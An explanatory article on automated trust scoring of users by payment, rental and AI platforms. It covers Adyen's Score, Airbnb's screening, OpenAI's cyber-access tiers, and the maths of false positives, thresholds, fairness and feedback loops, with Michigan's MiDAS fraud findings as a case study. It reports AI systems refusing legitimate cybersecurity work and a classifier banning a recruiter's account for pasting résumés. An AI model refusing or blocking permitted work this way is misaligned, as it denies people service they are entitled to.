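# Automated Trust Scoring of People Who Use AI Agents and Online Platforms

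## What a trust score is and how it decides who gets service

A trust score is a number or category, produced by software, that estimates how likely a person is to defraud, misuse or harm a service. Companies use these scores to decide who may open an account, rent a home, receive a payout or get an AI model's help with a sensitive task. Trust scoring extends the older practice of credit scoring, which estimates whether a customer will pay, to fraud, stolen cards, destructive house guests and malicious software. Even an inexpensive service can depend on a credit score. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of insufficient credit standing. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises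 in such assessments, instead of examining the customer's finances itself.

A signal is a piece of data that feeds the score, such as a device, a payment, a complaint or the content of a request. A flag is the mark that software places on a person or account when a score or rule crosses a set threshold. Deactivation is the suspension or closure of a customer's or worker's account. A false positive is an honest person who is flagged, and a false negative is an abusive person who is not. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, see its grounds, challenge it and get it corrected. The Austrian customer had little of it at first; an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved".

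### From signal to action

*Identify and mitigate user risk*, a guide from the payment company Adyen, describes the company's scoring tool, Score. The tool is for online marketplaces and other platforms that pay out money to sellers, and it rates those sellers and other account holders.

Adyen's Score uses the identity information that payment firms collect under "know your customer" rules, such as names, addresses and bank account numbers, along with transaction records. Adyen evaluates the identity information in real time and updates the transaction data daily. Fixed rules and machine-learning models search this data for anomalies. A rule may flag a seller because their phone number is on a high-risk list, because their billing address and bank account are in different countries, or because card issuers have refused an unusual number of payments and indicated fraud. Each match produces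 a warning to the platform about that user, which Adyen calls a risk signal. Platforms can also write their own rules, which can be blunt. *Identify and mitigate account holder risk*, Adyen's guide to an older version of the product, gives the example of a platform that wants a warning for every account holder at one bank.

The warnings contribute to a score from 0 to 100. Each warning has a weight based on how severe the damage would be if the suspected scenario were real, and the platform can change these weights. Sharing a bank account with a previously suspended user, for example, raises the score strongly. The older guide defines the score as the "degree of unusualness" of a person's activity, and according to both guides, even a score of 100 does not confirm fraud. A score of 80 therefore does not mean that a seller has an 80% chance of being a criminal. Platforms use the score to rank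 people for attention, and because each platform sets its own rules and weights, the same behaviour can produce different scores on different platforms.

Adyen also links users who share data and gives the whole group one score. In the guide's example, user A has bank account ABZ003 and a score of 20. User B then signs up with the same bank account. Adyen links the two and sets B's score to 100, which raises A's score to 100 as well, although A has done nothing new. This method is useful against banned fraudsters who return under another name. But it would also link a couple with a joint account, and the guide lists "two users with the same name" as an example of shared data.

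The platform decides what happens next. A score of 100 triggers nothing by itself, and Adyen does not stop payouts by default. The platform may have its staff review each case, or it may set up automatic actions, such as blocking payouts whenever a certain warning appears. It can demand stricter identity checks, disable payouts or suspend the account. In the older version, a reviewer could also mark a warning as a false positive. A frozen payout may therefore result from Adyen's default rules, the platform's own rules and weights, and perhaps a reviewer's decision. The seller deals only with the platform, much as the Austrian customer dealt only with the phone company.

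Every automatic action needs a threshold that triggers it, and the choice of threshold determines how many honest users are wrongly stopped and how many abusers are missed. Lowering the threshold stops more abusers but also more honest users. Precision, the share of flagged people who really are abusive, depends on the threshold, on how well the signals separate the two groups, and on the base rate, which is the share of abusers among everyone scored.

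The actions range from limiting a single request to deactivating an account. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists safety measures that block or slow a request, or reroute it to a fallback model. The user keeps the account but gets a weaker service. OpenAI says it deactivates accounts for breaches of its policies or terms, suspicious activity that points to a hijacked account, repeated violations despite warnings, and failure to complete an identity check. Some closures are brief. According to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*, the AI company Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, in April 2026 over "suspicious" activity. His account was back within hours of a viral post about the suspension, which reached a larger audience than most suspended users can count on.

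### Who rates whom

Scoring takes place in four kinds of relationship, and what a person can lose depends on the kind. In the most familiar, a company scores its customers, who can lose a contract, a booking or a payout.

Workers can lose income when a platform scores them poorly. Gig platforms use customer reviews as signals when they score drivers and freelancers. *Reputation Agent*, a Northeastern University research project on fairer reviews, describes how customers blame workers for things outside their control, as when a passenger marks down an Uber driver for a traffic jam. Workers can lose future jobs, payment for work already done, or their accounts because of such reviews.

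An AI model can also judge the person it is talking to, with little evidence besides the words of the request. The judgement may lead only to one refused answer, with no score recorded, or it may count against the account. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs reports losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in candidates' résumés. The recruiter was screening them for roles in offensive security, which involves attacking systems with their owners' permission. OpenAI rejected the appeal. The recruiter attributes the ban to the résumés, but OpenAI may have had other grounds. Such a mistake is plausible, though, because résumés for this work use many of the same words as plans for a criminal attack.

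The newest relationship is between a person and an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as buying or hiring on someone's behalf. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a marketplace where agents hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary, warns that a market which matches people to gigs by algorithmic score could repeat a failure at Amazon, where an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of the company's hiring data learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon scrapped the tool before using it on candidates, so the case shows what such scores can pick up but is not an example of actual harm. When agents make payments, a risk signal about a person could also pass from one system to the next.

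### What Airbnb patented and what it says it uses

An early dispute over trust scores, involving the home-rental company Airbnb, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to learn which scoring method a company uses. In 2017 Airbnb bought Trooly, a start-up that did background checks and had patented a way to rate people from the traces they leave online. Airbnb's later patent, *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person*, describes the method. It belongs to the same patent family, which goes back to an application from September 2014.

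The software starts with identifying details such as a name, email address, phone number or device identifier. It uses these to search social networks, blogs, news sites, public records and commercial databases, and gives each document an identity score for how well it matches the person. It then extracts what the person wrote, or what the text reveals about them, and looks for words, images or links that a dictionary associates with a trait. The traits include personality traits such as conscientiousness, neuroticism, narcissism, psychopathy and "badness", and behaviours such as crime, using fake profiles, involvement in civil litigation and sex work. The software weights the matches to produce a metric for each trait, and a rule-based or machine-learning system combines the metrics into a trustworthiness score. If a second person declares trust in the first, the software adjusts the first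 person's score based on the second's. It can store the scores of many people in a database.

In February 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, filed a complaint about Airbnb with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *Trust in Trustworthiness Ratings?*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, summarises the complaint. EPIC alleged that Airbnb gave prospective renters secret ratings that were "biased, unprovable, and not replicable", and that this was an unfair practice because renters could not reasonably avoid the harm. It also argued that the ratings were consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on files that companies compile about consumers, and that Airbnb lacked the accuracy procedures the Act requires. The FTC does not generally respond in public to complaints from outside groups.

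The complaint's weak point is its reliance on the patent, since a company can patent an invention without building it. EPIC's *Supplemental Letter*, sent to the FTC in August 2022, states that Airbnb's system assigns personality traits to customers, but also says that "little is known" about Airbnb's use of Trooly's technology. Futurism's *Don't Judge* reported that Airbnb declined to comment when the *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper, asked how far it used the tool. *Is Airbnb using an algorithm to ban users from the platform?* (2022), by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, took Airbnb's repeated updates to the patent as a hint of active use, but companies also maintain patents they never use.

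CHOICE's interviews give firmer evidence, but only that Airbnb has linked an account to material from outside its own platform. A Melbourne masseur received an email in which Airbnb explained that his account "was linked to online ads for adult services". Sex work is one of the behaviours in the patent, but an ordinary search could have made the same link, so the email doesn't show that Airbnb used the patented system. Airbnb gave no reason for closing the account of Renae Macheda, who works in real estate and reported nothing but good reviews, and nothing in her case proves that a score was behind the closure.

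Airbnb acknowledges scoring bookings. EPIC quotes its website: "Every Airbnb reservation is scored for risk before it's confirmed." Airbnb's *Building trust* lists time on the platform, past positive reviews, distance from the listing and length of the trip as factors. Airbnb's *Cracking down on summer holiday parties with anti-party technology* adds the type of listing and whether the booking is last-minute. The purpose is to prevent disruptive parties. Airbnb's *Our anti-party system returns for July 4 weekend* (2026) reports that these defences steered more than 20,000 people in the United States away from booking an entire home over the July 4 weekend of 2025. Those people could still book a private room or a hotel, so their options were limited but they were not refused service entirely.

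Airbnb also reports that fewer than about 0.06% of its US stays in 2025 led to a party complaint. It presents the figure as a sign of success, but the rate could be low because the screening works or because such parties were rare to begin with. No one can observe how many of the 20,000 would have held a party. EPIC objects that the ordinary factors may stand in for race and income. A rule about distance could keep people from mostly minority areas out of certain neighbourhoods, and people with inflexible jobs may be able to travel only at weekends. EPIC's letter includes no measurements of this risk.

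### Access by positive proof

Adyen and Airbnb admit people by default and look for reasons to stop them. A service can also restrict everybody and then lift the restriction for those who prove themselves. OpenAI does this with cybersecurity. Its models ordinarily refuse some requests that could help an attacker, which also hampers the people who defend systems. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it now runs under the name Daybreak, it reduces the refusals for people and organisations it has vetted. The tiers, as OpenAI describes them, are these:

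| Access level | What the user gets | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General-purpose models with ordinary safeguards; no specialised cyber models | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards | Adults as individuals, and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on a wider range of models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber | Organisations only |

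The tier acts as a categorical trust score. OpenAI bases approval on identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The verification company Persona checks individuals' identities using a government ID and signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

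Individuals also need a paid plan, OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting, and a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. The key is a small device that holds a sign-in credential nobody can copy off it. The setting disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) first set a deadline of June 1, 2026, and Biometric Update later reported September 1. OpenAI's current help page says existing members had to comply by October 1. A member without a qualifying key can lose the reduced refusals but keeps the ChatGPT account and its chats. To regain access, the member must add a key, verify their identity again, and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed.

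Under this arrangement, an honest researcher can be denied access because verification fails, even if nobody has flagged them. In August 2026 several members wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that their approved status had vanished without notice. OpenAI blamed a technical issue and asked those affected to verify again. Some reported that the new check found them ineligible, and one was locked out of the process after three attempts. The thread cannot show how common the problem was, because it mainly attracts people who had it. OpenAI later apologised, writing that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. It is unclear from this wording whether the original approvals were sound. Rejected members have little way to find out, because OpenAI says its support staff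 cannot give details of the checks behind a verification decision. It says they cannot override the decision either.

### The operators' case

Operators have good reason to score people, because abuse costs them money. Stripe, a payment company, reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on its network are linked to multi-account abuse, in which one person opens many accounts to collect free credits or spread out the use of stolen cards. Stripe published that figure while promoting a tool to prevent such abuse. It gave a lower figure, about 7% or one in fourteen, in an interview in Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent Native World*. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions. Each fake trial of an AI product uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. According to Stripe, AI start-ups that let anyone sign up for a free trial and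 connect directly to their models see ten times as many abuse attempts as AI companies that sell to large firms.

A company that could not tell these users apart would have to treat everyone as a suspect. It could end free trials, demand identity documents from every newcomer, or refuse all risky requests. The clearest example is cybersecurity, where a defender testing a system and a criminal planning to break into it may type the same question. The model can answer both, refuse both, or take account of who is asking. OpenAI's announcement *Trusted Access for Cyber* defends the third option as a way to reduce friction for defenders while preventing data theft, malware and unauthorised testing. Scores can also replace cruder rules. Airbnb's earlier system focused on guests under 25 who had no positive reviews and were booking close to home. In a statement quoted by EPIC, the company described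 its newer screening as a "more robust and sophisticated version". A young guest with a plausible trip may fare better when a system weighs many factors than under a rule based mainly on age.

There is also an argument for some secrecy, since abusers who cycle through aliases to avoid detection would benefit from a published list of signals and weights. But that hardly explains why Renae Macheda could not learn what she was supposed to have done. Knowing that scores are needed does little to help a company decide how strict they should be. Stripe's figures count suspected abuse, but to choose a threshold, a company would also need to know how many honest customers it turned away.

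## What probability theory says about wrongly flagged people

A company can estimate how many honest customers it turns away if it knows three numbers: the base rate of abuse, the detection rate (the share of abusive people its system flags) and the false positive rate (the share of honest people its system flags). A person with a flagged account has a different question, which is how likely the flag is to be right. The answer is the system's precision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives precision in terms of the other three:

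precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of accounts that the system flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

Suppose that 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive, and that the system catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 abusers and 9,900 of the 990,000 honest users. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are abusers, is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. Because honest users far outnumber abusers, more than half of the people flagged are honest even though the system classifies almost 99% of accounts correctly.

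The same system does far better or worse when the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 7% | 63,000 | 9,300 | 87% |
| One in six | 150,000 | 8,333 | 95% |

The last two rows use Stripe's two figures for multi-account abuse at AI companies. If either is close to the truth, a decent detector of fake sign-ups will mostly flag the right people. Customers who plan a serious cyberattack are much rarer, so a search for them belongs near the top of the table or above it. Precision measured on one kind of abuse is therefore weak evidence of precision on another.

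*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. The paper imagines a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that misses nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Catching more abusers hardly improves precision. In the table's first row, catching all of them instead of 90% would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 90%.

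Outsiders can seldom do this calculation for a real system. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which analyses predictions of violence, notes that major studies of the risk scores used before criminal trials typically report AUC but rarely precision at the threshold in use. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen offender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-offender. It does not depend on the base rate, so most flags can be wrong even when AUC is high.

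### Where to set the threshold

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on if a missed abuser would do great damage. Suppose the software gives each person a probability p of being abusive. Blocking that person prevents an expected loss of p times the cost of a missed abuser, and it causes an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong block. Blocking does more good than harm when

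p > cost of a wrong block ÷ (cost of a wrong block + cost of a missed abuser)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Those ratios imply thresholds from about 28% down to 6% or less.

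The formula requires a real probability, and many scores are not probabilities. Adyen's score of 80, for example, does not mean an 80% chance of fraud. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues that when software labels an essay "98% AI-generated", an instructor can't read the label as a probability without knowing how common AI-written essays were in the data behind it.

The formula also doesn't specify whose costs to count. Suppose a missed abuser costs the operator $100 in fraud, while a wrongly blocked customer costs the operator $10 in lost profit and loses another $90 through a cancelled trip or days without income. If the operator counts only its own losses, it blocks anyone whose probability of being abusive is above 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. If everyone's losses count, the threshold is 100 ÷ 200, or 50%. Blocking a customer with a 20% chance of being abusive saves the operator an expected $20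 and costs it an expected $8, so the operator blocks, even though the expected cost to everyone, including the customer, is $80. An operator that bears the fraud but not the losses of the people it wrongly excludes will be too strict from society's point of view, even if it acts in good faith and its scores are accurate.

The argument that the operator is too strict weakens when abusers mainly hurt third parties. If each missed abuser also does $900 of damage to outsiders, such as the neighbours of a party house or the victims of a hacked company, society's threshold falls to 100 ÷ 1,100, the same 9% that the operator chose out of self-interest. If the outside damage is greater, the operator is too lax. The argument is therefore least convincing for dangerous misuse, and most convincing for losses that fall on the company, such as free-trial abuse, and for exclusions that hurt the person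 excluded, such as a worker who loses income.

### A second check

An operator can reduce wrong flags by requiring more evidence before it flags anyone. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models systems that flag a person who matches some number of suspicious attributes. Wrong flags fall very quickly as the required number rises, but a system with an extreme requirement flags almost nobody, guilty or innocent. Defenders of scoring can better answer the base-rate problem by pointing out that a flag need not lead straight to a ban. The operator can start with a mild step, such as an identity check or a delayed payout, and ban only those who fail.

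Suppose the platform in the first example gives all 18,900 flagged users a check, and 90% of the abusers and 5% of the honest users fail it. If the platform bans only those who fail, it bans 8,100 abusers and 495 honest people, and precision rises from 48% to 94%. The table below compares this with banning everyone flagged. It uses the costs from the previous example, excluding damage to third parties, and assumes each check costs the operator $1. It ignores the few minutes honest users spend on the check.

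| | Ban everyone flagged | Ban after a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people banned | 9,900 | 495 |
| Abusers missed | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Precision of bans | 48% | 94% |
| Cost to the operator | $199,000 | $213,850 |
| Cost to everyone, operator included | $1,090,000 | $258,400 |

The second check cuts the total cost by about three-quarters, but the operator loses nearly $15,000 by adding it, because 900 more abusers get through and most of the savings go to honest users. With different figures the operator could come out ahead, but the example shows why a company might not use a cheap remedy.

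The remedy also depends on the second check using different evidence from the first. If a reviewer looks at the same signals that misled the software, many honest people will fail twice. If half of the wrongly flagged users failed again, the platform would ban 4,950 honest users, and precision would reach only 62%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a check that used different evidence. Someone impersonated a Ferrari executive, and the intended victim stopped the attempt by testing the caller on knowledge the two should have shared, which worked regardless of the quality of the fake. The paper also stresses timing, since a check made after the money has gone cannot prevent the loss.

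Operators whose signals are too weak for immediate action can also wait before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies with a built-in waiting time, because acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless. Axelsson's concern about human reviewers applies here too. Drawing on studies of power stations and factories, he expected staff to lose faith in a system when half its alarms were false. A reviewer who stops looking closely is a poor second check, whether they routinely dismiss flags or confirm them.

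### What appeal figures reveal

All these calculations assume a known false positive rate, but outsiders usually have, at best, figures on appeals. If every reversal is correct, the number of reversals divided by the number of bans is a lower limit on the share of bans that were wrong. If reviewers sometimes reinstate abusers, the limit is lower.

The overturn rate, O/A, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of bans that were wrong. If a platform bans 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 40 bans are reversed, the overturn rate is 40%. If abusers rarely appeal and honest people nearly always do, those 40 might be all the mistakes there were, and the true error rate would be 4%. But most honest people may never have seen the notice, or may have given up. If 600 of the 900 people who didn't appeal were honest, at least 64% of the bans were wrong. Reviewers' mistakes add to the uncertainty,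 because a wrongful ban goes uncounted whenever they reject an honest person's appeal.

This uncertainty affects the ban and appeal figures that Anthropic and other companies publish. An operator could resolve much of it by reinvestigating a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. That would still not reveal the abusers among the people it accepted, which is part of the problem known as selective labels.

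### Why groups cannot be treated equally in every respect

Even an operator that knew its error rates exactly would face a conflict when abuse is more common in one group than in another. Chouldechova rearranges the terms of Bayes' rule:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection rate

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the base rate is 2% among new customers and 1% among established ones, and the system achieves 50% precision and 90% detection in both groups. It will wrongly flag about 1.8% of honest new customers and 0.9% of honest established ones. If the operator instead held the false positive rate at 1% for both groups, with detection still at 90%, precision would be 65% for new customers and 48% for established ones, so a flag would be more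 likely to be correct for a new customer.

This conflict led to a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk labels were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

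Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same actual rate of abuse in each group, honest people should have the same average score in each group, and so should abusive people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions conflict in the same way when they need to hold only approximately. Replacing the software with human judges would not resolve the conflict, because the theorem applies to them too.

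But it doesn't excuse every disparity. A system may serve one group badly because its signals are worse for that group, and better data could then help. The recorded base rates may also be wrong, especially if investigators look harder at one group than another.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined tens of thousands of its own flags, including those nobody had appealed. In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find fraud in unemployment claims. The system compared claims with employers' wage records. One method spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of 13 weeks, so a truthful report of no income in the later weeks would look like a lie.

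*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what followed. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer came within 10 days (14 for people who used paper mail), the agency's rules treated the silence as intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also counted as intentional fraud, even when the claimant denied any intent to deceive. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and it could seize tax refunds and wages. The system, which the court called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", ran on fixed decision rules that the agency had written.

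The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results of the agency's review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, which matches the total in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

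Many accounts give a higher error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure from a review of only some of the cases. The same district court's 2018 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, which took its facts from the plaintiffs' complaint, applies the figure to 22,427 computer-made findings. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to more than 60,000 findings, which the final review does not support.

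According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not meant to cheat. Others had been entitled all along. The State of Michigan's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 of the cases in which staff had taken part and attributes 72% of the reversals to wage averaging. The agency reversed such findings unless an employer supplied week-by-week figures, which employers often failed to do, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof that the claimant was innocent. But an accusation of fraud needs proof, and the agency had imposed penalties without it.

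The rarity of fraud alone cannot explain these results, because the averaging rule created discrepancies where there were none. Human involvement helped less than one might hope, because staff could make findings using the same decision rules as the computer, which made them a weak second check. The lower reversal rate in their cases may also be partly due to which cases the computer passed on.

The review also allows a rare comparison between appeal figures and actual errors. Only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total, were appealed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that judges had upheld just 8% of the fraud findings they heard and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. If that rate held for all 4,955 appeals, and every finding not upheld counts as a reversal, O/A was 92% and O/B about 7%. With the reversals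 from the later review added, the real share of wrong findings was roughly 72%. O/A was therefore 20 percentage points too high, while O/B, the supposedly safe lower limit, left out nine-tenths of the reversals.

The low number of appeals probably had much to do with late notice. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the complaint summarised in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) alleged that "the vast majority" learned of the finding only after the deadline. However, the lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted deleting emails from the agency, and in 2023 the appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors against the remaining plaintiffs.

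The agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes. According to the complaint, its contingency fund, which received the penalties, grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. An ordinary business loses a sale when it wrongly excludes a customer, but the agency could collect money from a person it wrongly accused. It stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

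## What theory says about feedback loops in scoring

Michigan learned how often its fraud findings were wrong because staff reopened tens of thousands of old cases. An operator that only retrains its system on recent records can miss such errors, because the system's earlier decisions helped determine what those records contain. This is a feedback loop, in which decisions based on a score change the data used for later scores. Errors can persist or grow no matter how much new data arrives.

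### People who never get to prove the score wrong

A platform that turns away a seller never finds out whether the seller would have cheated anyone. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. The known outcomes, or labels, are selective because earlier decisions determine which people have them.

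If the platform accepts an abuser, a complaint or a disputed payment will often expose the mistake, but if it refuses an honest seller, only a successful appeal will. The next batch of training data will therefore contain evidence that the system was too lenient but, apart from those appeals, none that it was too strict.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, called contraction, needs several human decision-makers who handle comparable cases and differ in strictness. The analyst starts with the people whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The model ranks them by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst can then compare failure rates to see whether the model or the stricter judge chose better, without guessing what people who stayed in jail would have done. A platform could do the same if its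 reviewers differ in strictness, but not if one program has always applied one rule.

Lenders have faced this gap for decades. Their remedy, called reject inference, is to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid and add the estimates to the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares nine corrections on data from Monedo, a lender that accepted 20–40% of applicants. Monedo had approved some loans at random, so the researchers could test each correction on a sample that represented all applicants. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798, and the best correction raised it to 0.817. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter cut it to 0.668.

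A platform uses something like that last method when it records every ban as confirmed abuse and trains its next model on those records. This would probably do less damage on a platform that bans 2% of its users than at a lender that refuses most applicants. But in the earlier example, where 1% of accounts were abusive, more than half of the people recorded as abusers would be honest.

The missing outcomes also distort tests of the model. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulated loans, testing on accepted customers gave an estimated default rate of about 1.4% among approved borrowers, but the true rate was about 21%. On Monedo's data, AUC estimates from such tests were typically off by 0.12. Assigning refused applicants a probability of default, instead of leaving them out, reduced the error to 0.01.

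Corrections like these rest on assumptions that the data often cannot confirm. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The paper concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct, because different assumptions about the refused applicants can fit the same records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that the recorded data account for who was accepted and that every kind of person had some chance of acceptance. The second assumption is rarely reasonable, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because decision-makers always refuse some kinds of people. The data then contain no outcomes for those people, and statistical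 adjustment cannot recover them.

The distortion is well documented in real data, including the Monedo results. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes, which made its predictions more accurate. The evidence that the distortion worsens over time is weaker and mixed. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) showing that repeated retraining with reject inference could raise accuracy while the detection rate collapsed. But in Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, the uncorrected model gradually improved as loans accumulated, though it never caught up with a model that had everyone's outcomes.

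### Looking harder at one group

A platform also lacks outcomes for accounts that it accepts but never investigates. Suppose it has 10,000 new sellers and 10,000 established ones, and 2% of each group are abusive. Reviewers check 2,000 new sellers and 1,000 established ones, chosen at random within each group, and find 40 abusers and 20. A model trained on these raw counts will rate new sellers twice as risky. What happens next depends on how the platform allots its next 3,000 reviews:

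| Basis for allotting reviews | New sellers | Established sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All to the group with more cases | 3,000 | 0 |
| Cases found per account checked | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Under the first rule, reviewers will again find about 40 and 20 abusers, which will seem to confirm the error. Under the second, they will never find another established abuser. Dividing the number of abusers found by the number of accounts checked gives 2% for both groups and removes the error. This works because the reviewers chose accounts at random. If they had picked the most suspicious accounts, the abuse rate among those they checked would exceed 2%, perhaps by more in one group than in the other.

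Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this loop as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for those recorded in another. Each day a police officer goes to the area matching a ball drawn at random, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If crime is equally common in both areas, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting counts, so no one can tell from the records that the crime rates are equal. If an officer's chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

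"Eventually" can be a very long time. In a rough calculation that ignores chance and starts from equal counts, recorded crime in the first area would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before the second received 90% of the patrols. If crime were twice as common in the second area, recorded crime in the first would have to grow only ninefold. Runaway feedback is therefore a practical danger mainly where real differences are large, or where an operator sends its reviewers only to the top-ranked group.

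The urn model assumes that the police keep only a count of crimes and that officers find crime at its true rate. Residents' reports, which do not depend on patrols, weaken the loop but do not remove it. Customer complaints could similarly weaken the loop on a platform, though they may be biased too, as with customer ratings of drivers.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of records from the places police visit more often. If officers go to one of two areas 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to how often officers visit the area has the same effect, and amounts to the division in the sellers' example.

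The evidence for this loop comes from a simulation by Ensign and colleagues, who took starting counts from police records in Oakland, California, and generated new crimes from estimates of drug use. In one comparison, 61% of patrols should have gone to the area with the most recorded incidents, based on the true crime rates, but the simulated system sent all of them there. With the correction, patrols appeared to settle at the right share. The study did not follow real patrols, which might respond to other information.

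### Scores that change the behaviour they predict

A score can also become accurate by changing what people do. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. On a marketplace, a frozen payout could leave a seller without the money to fill orders, and the resulting complaints would appear to justify the freeze.

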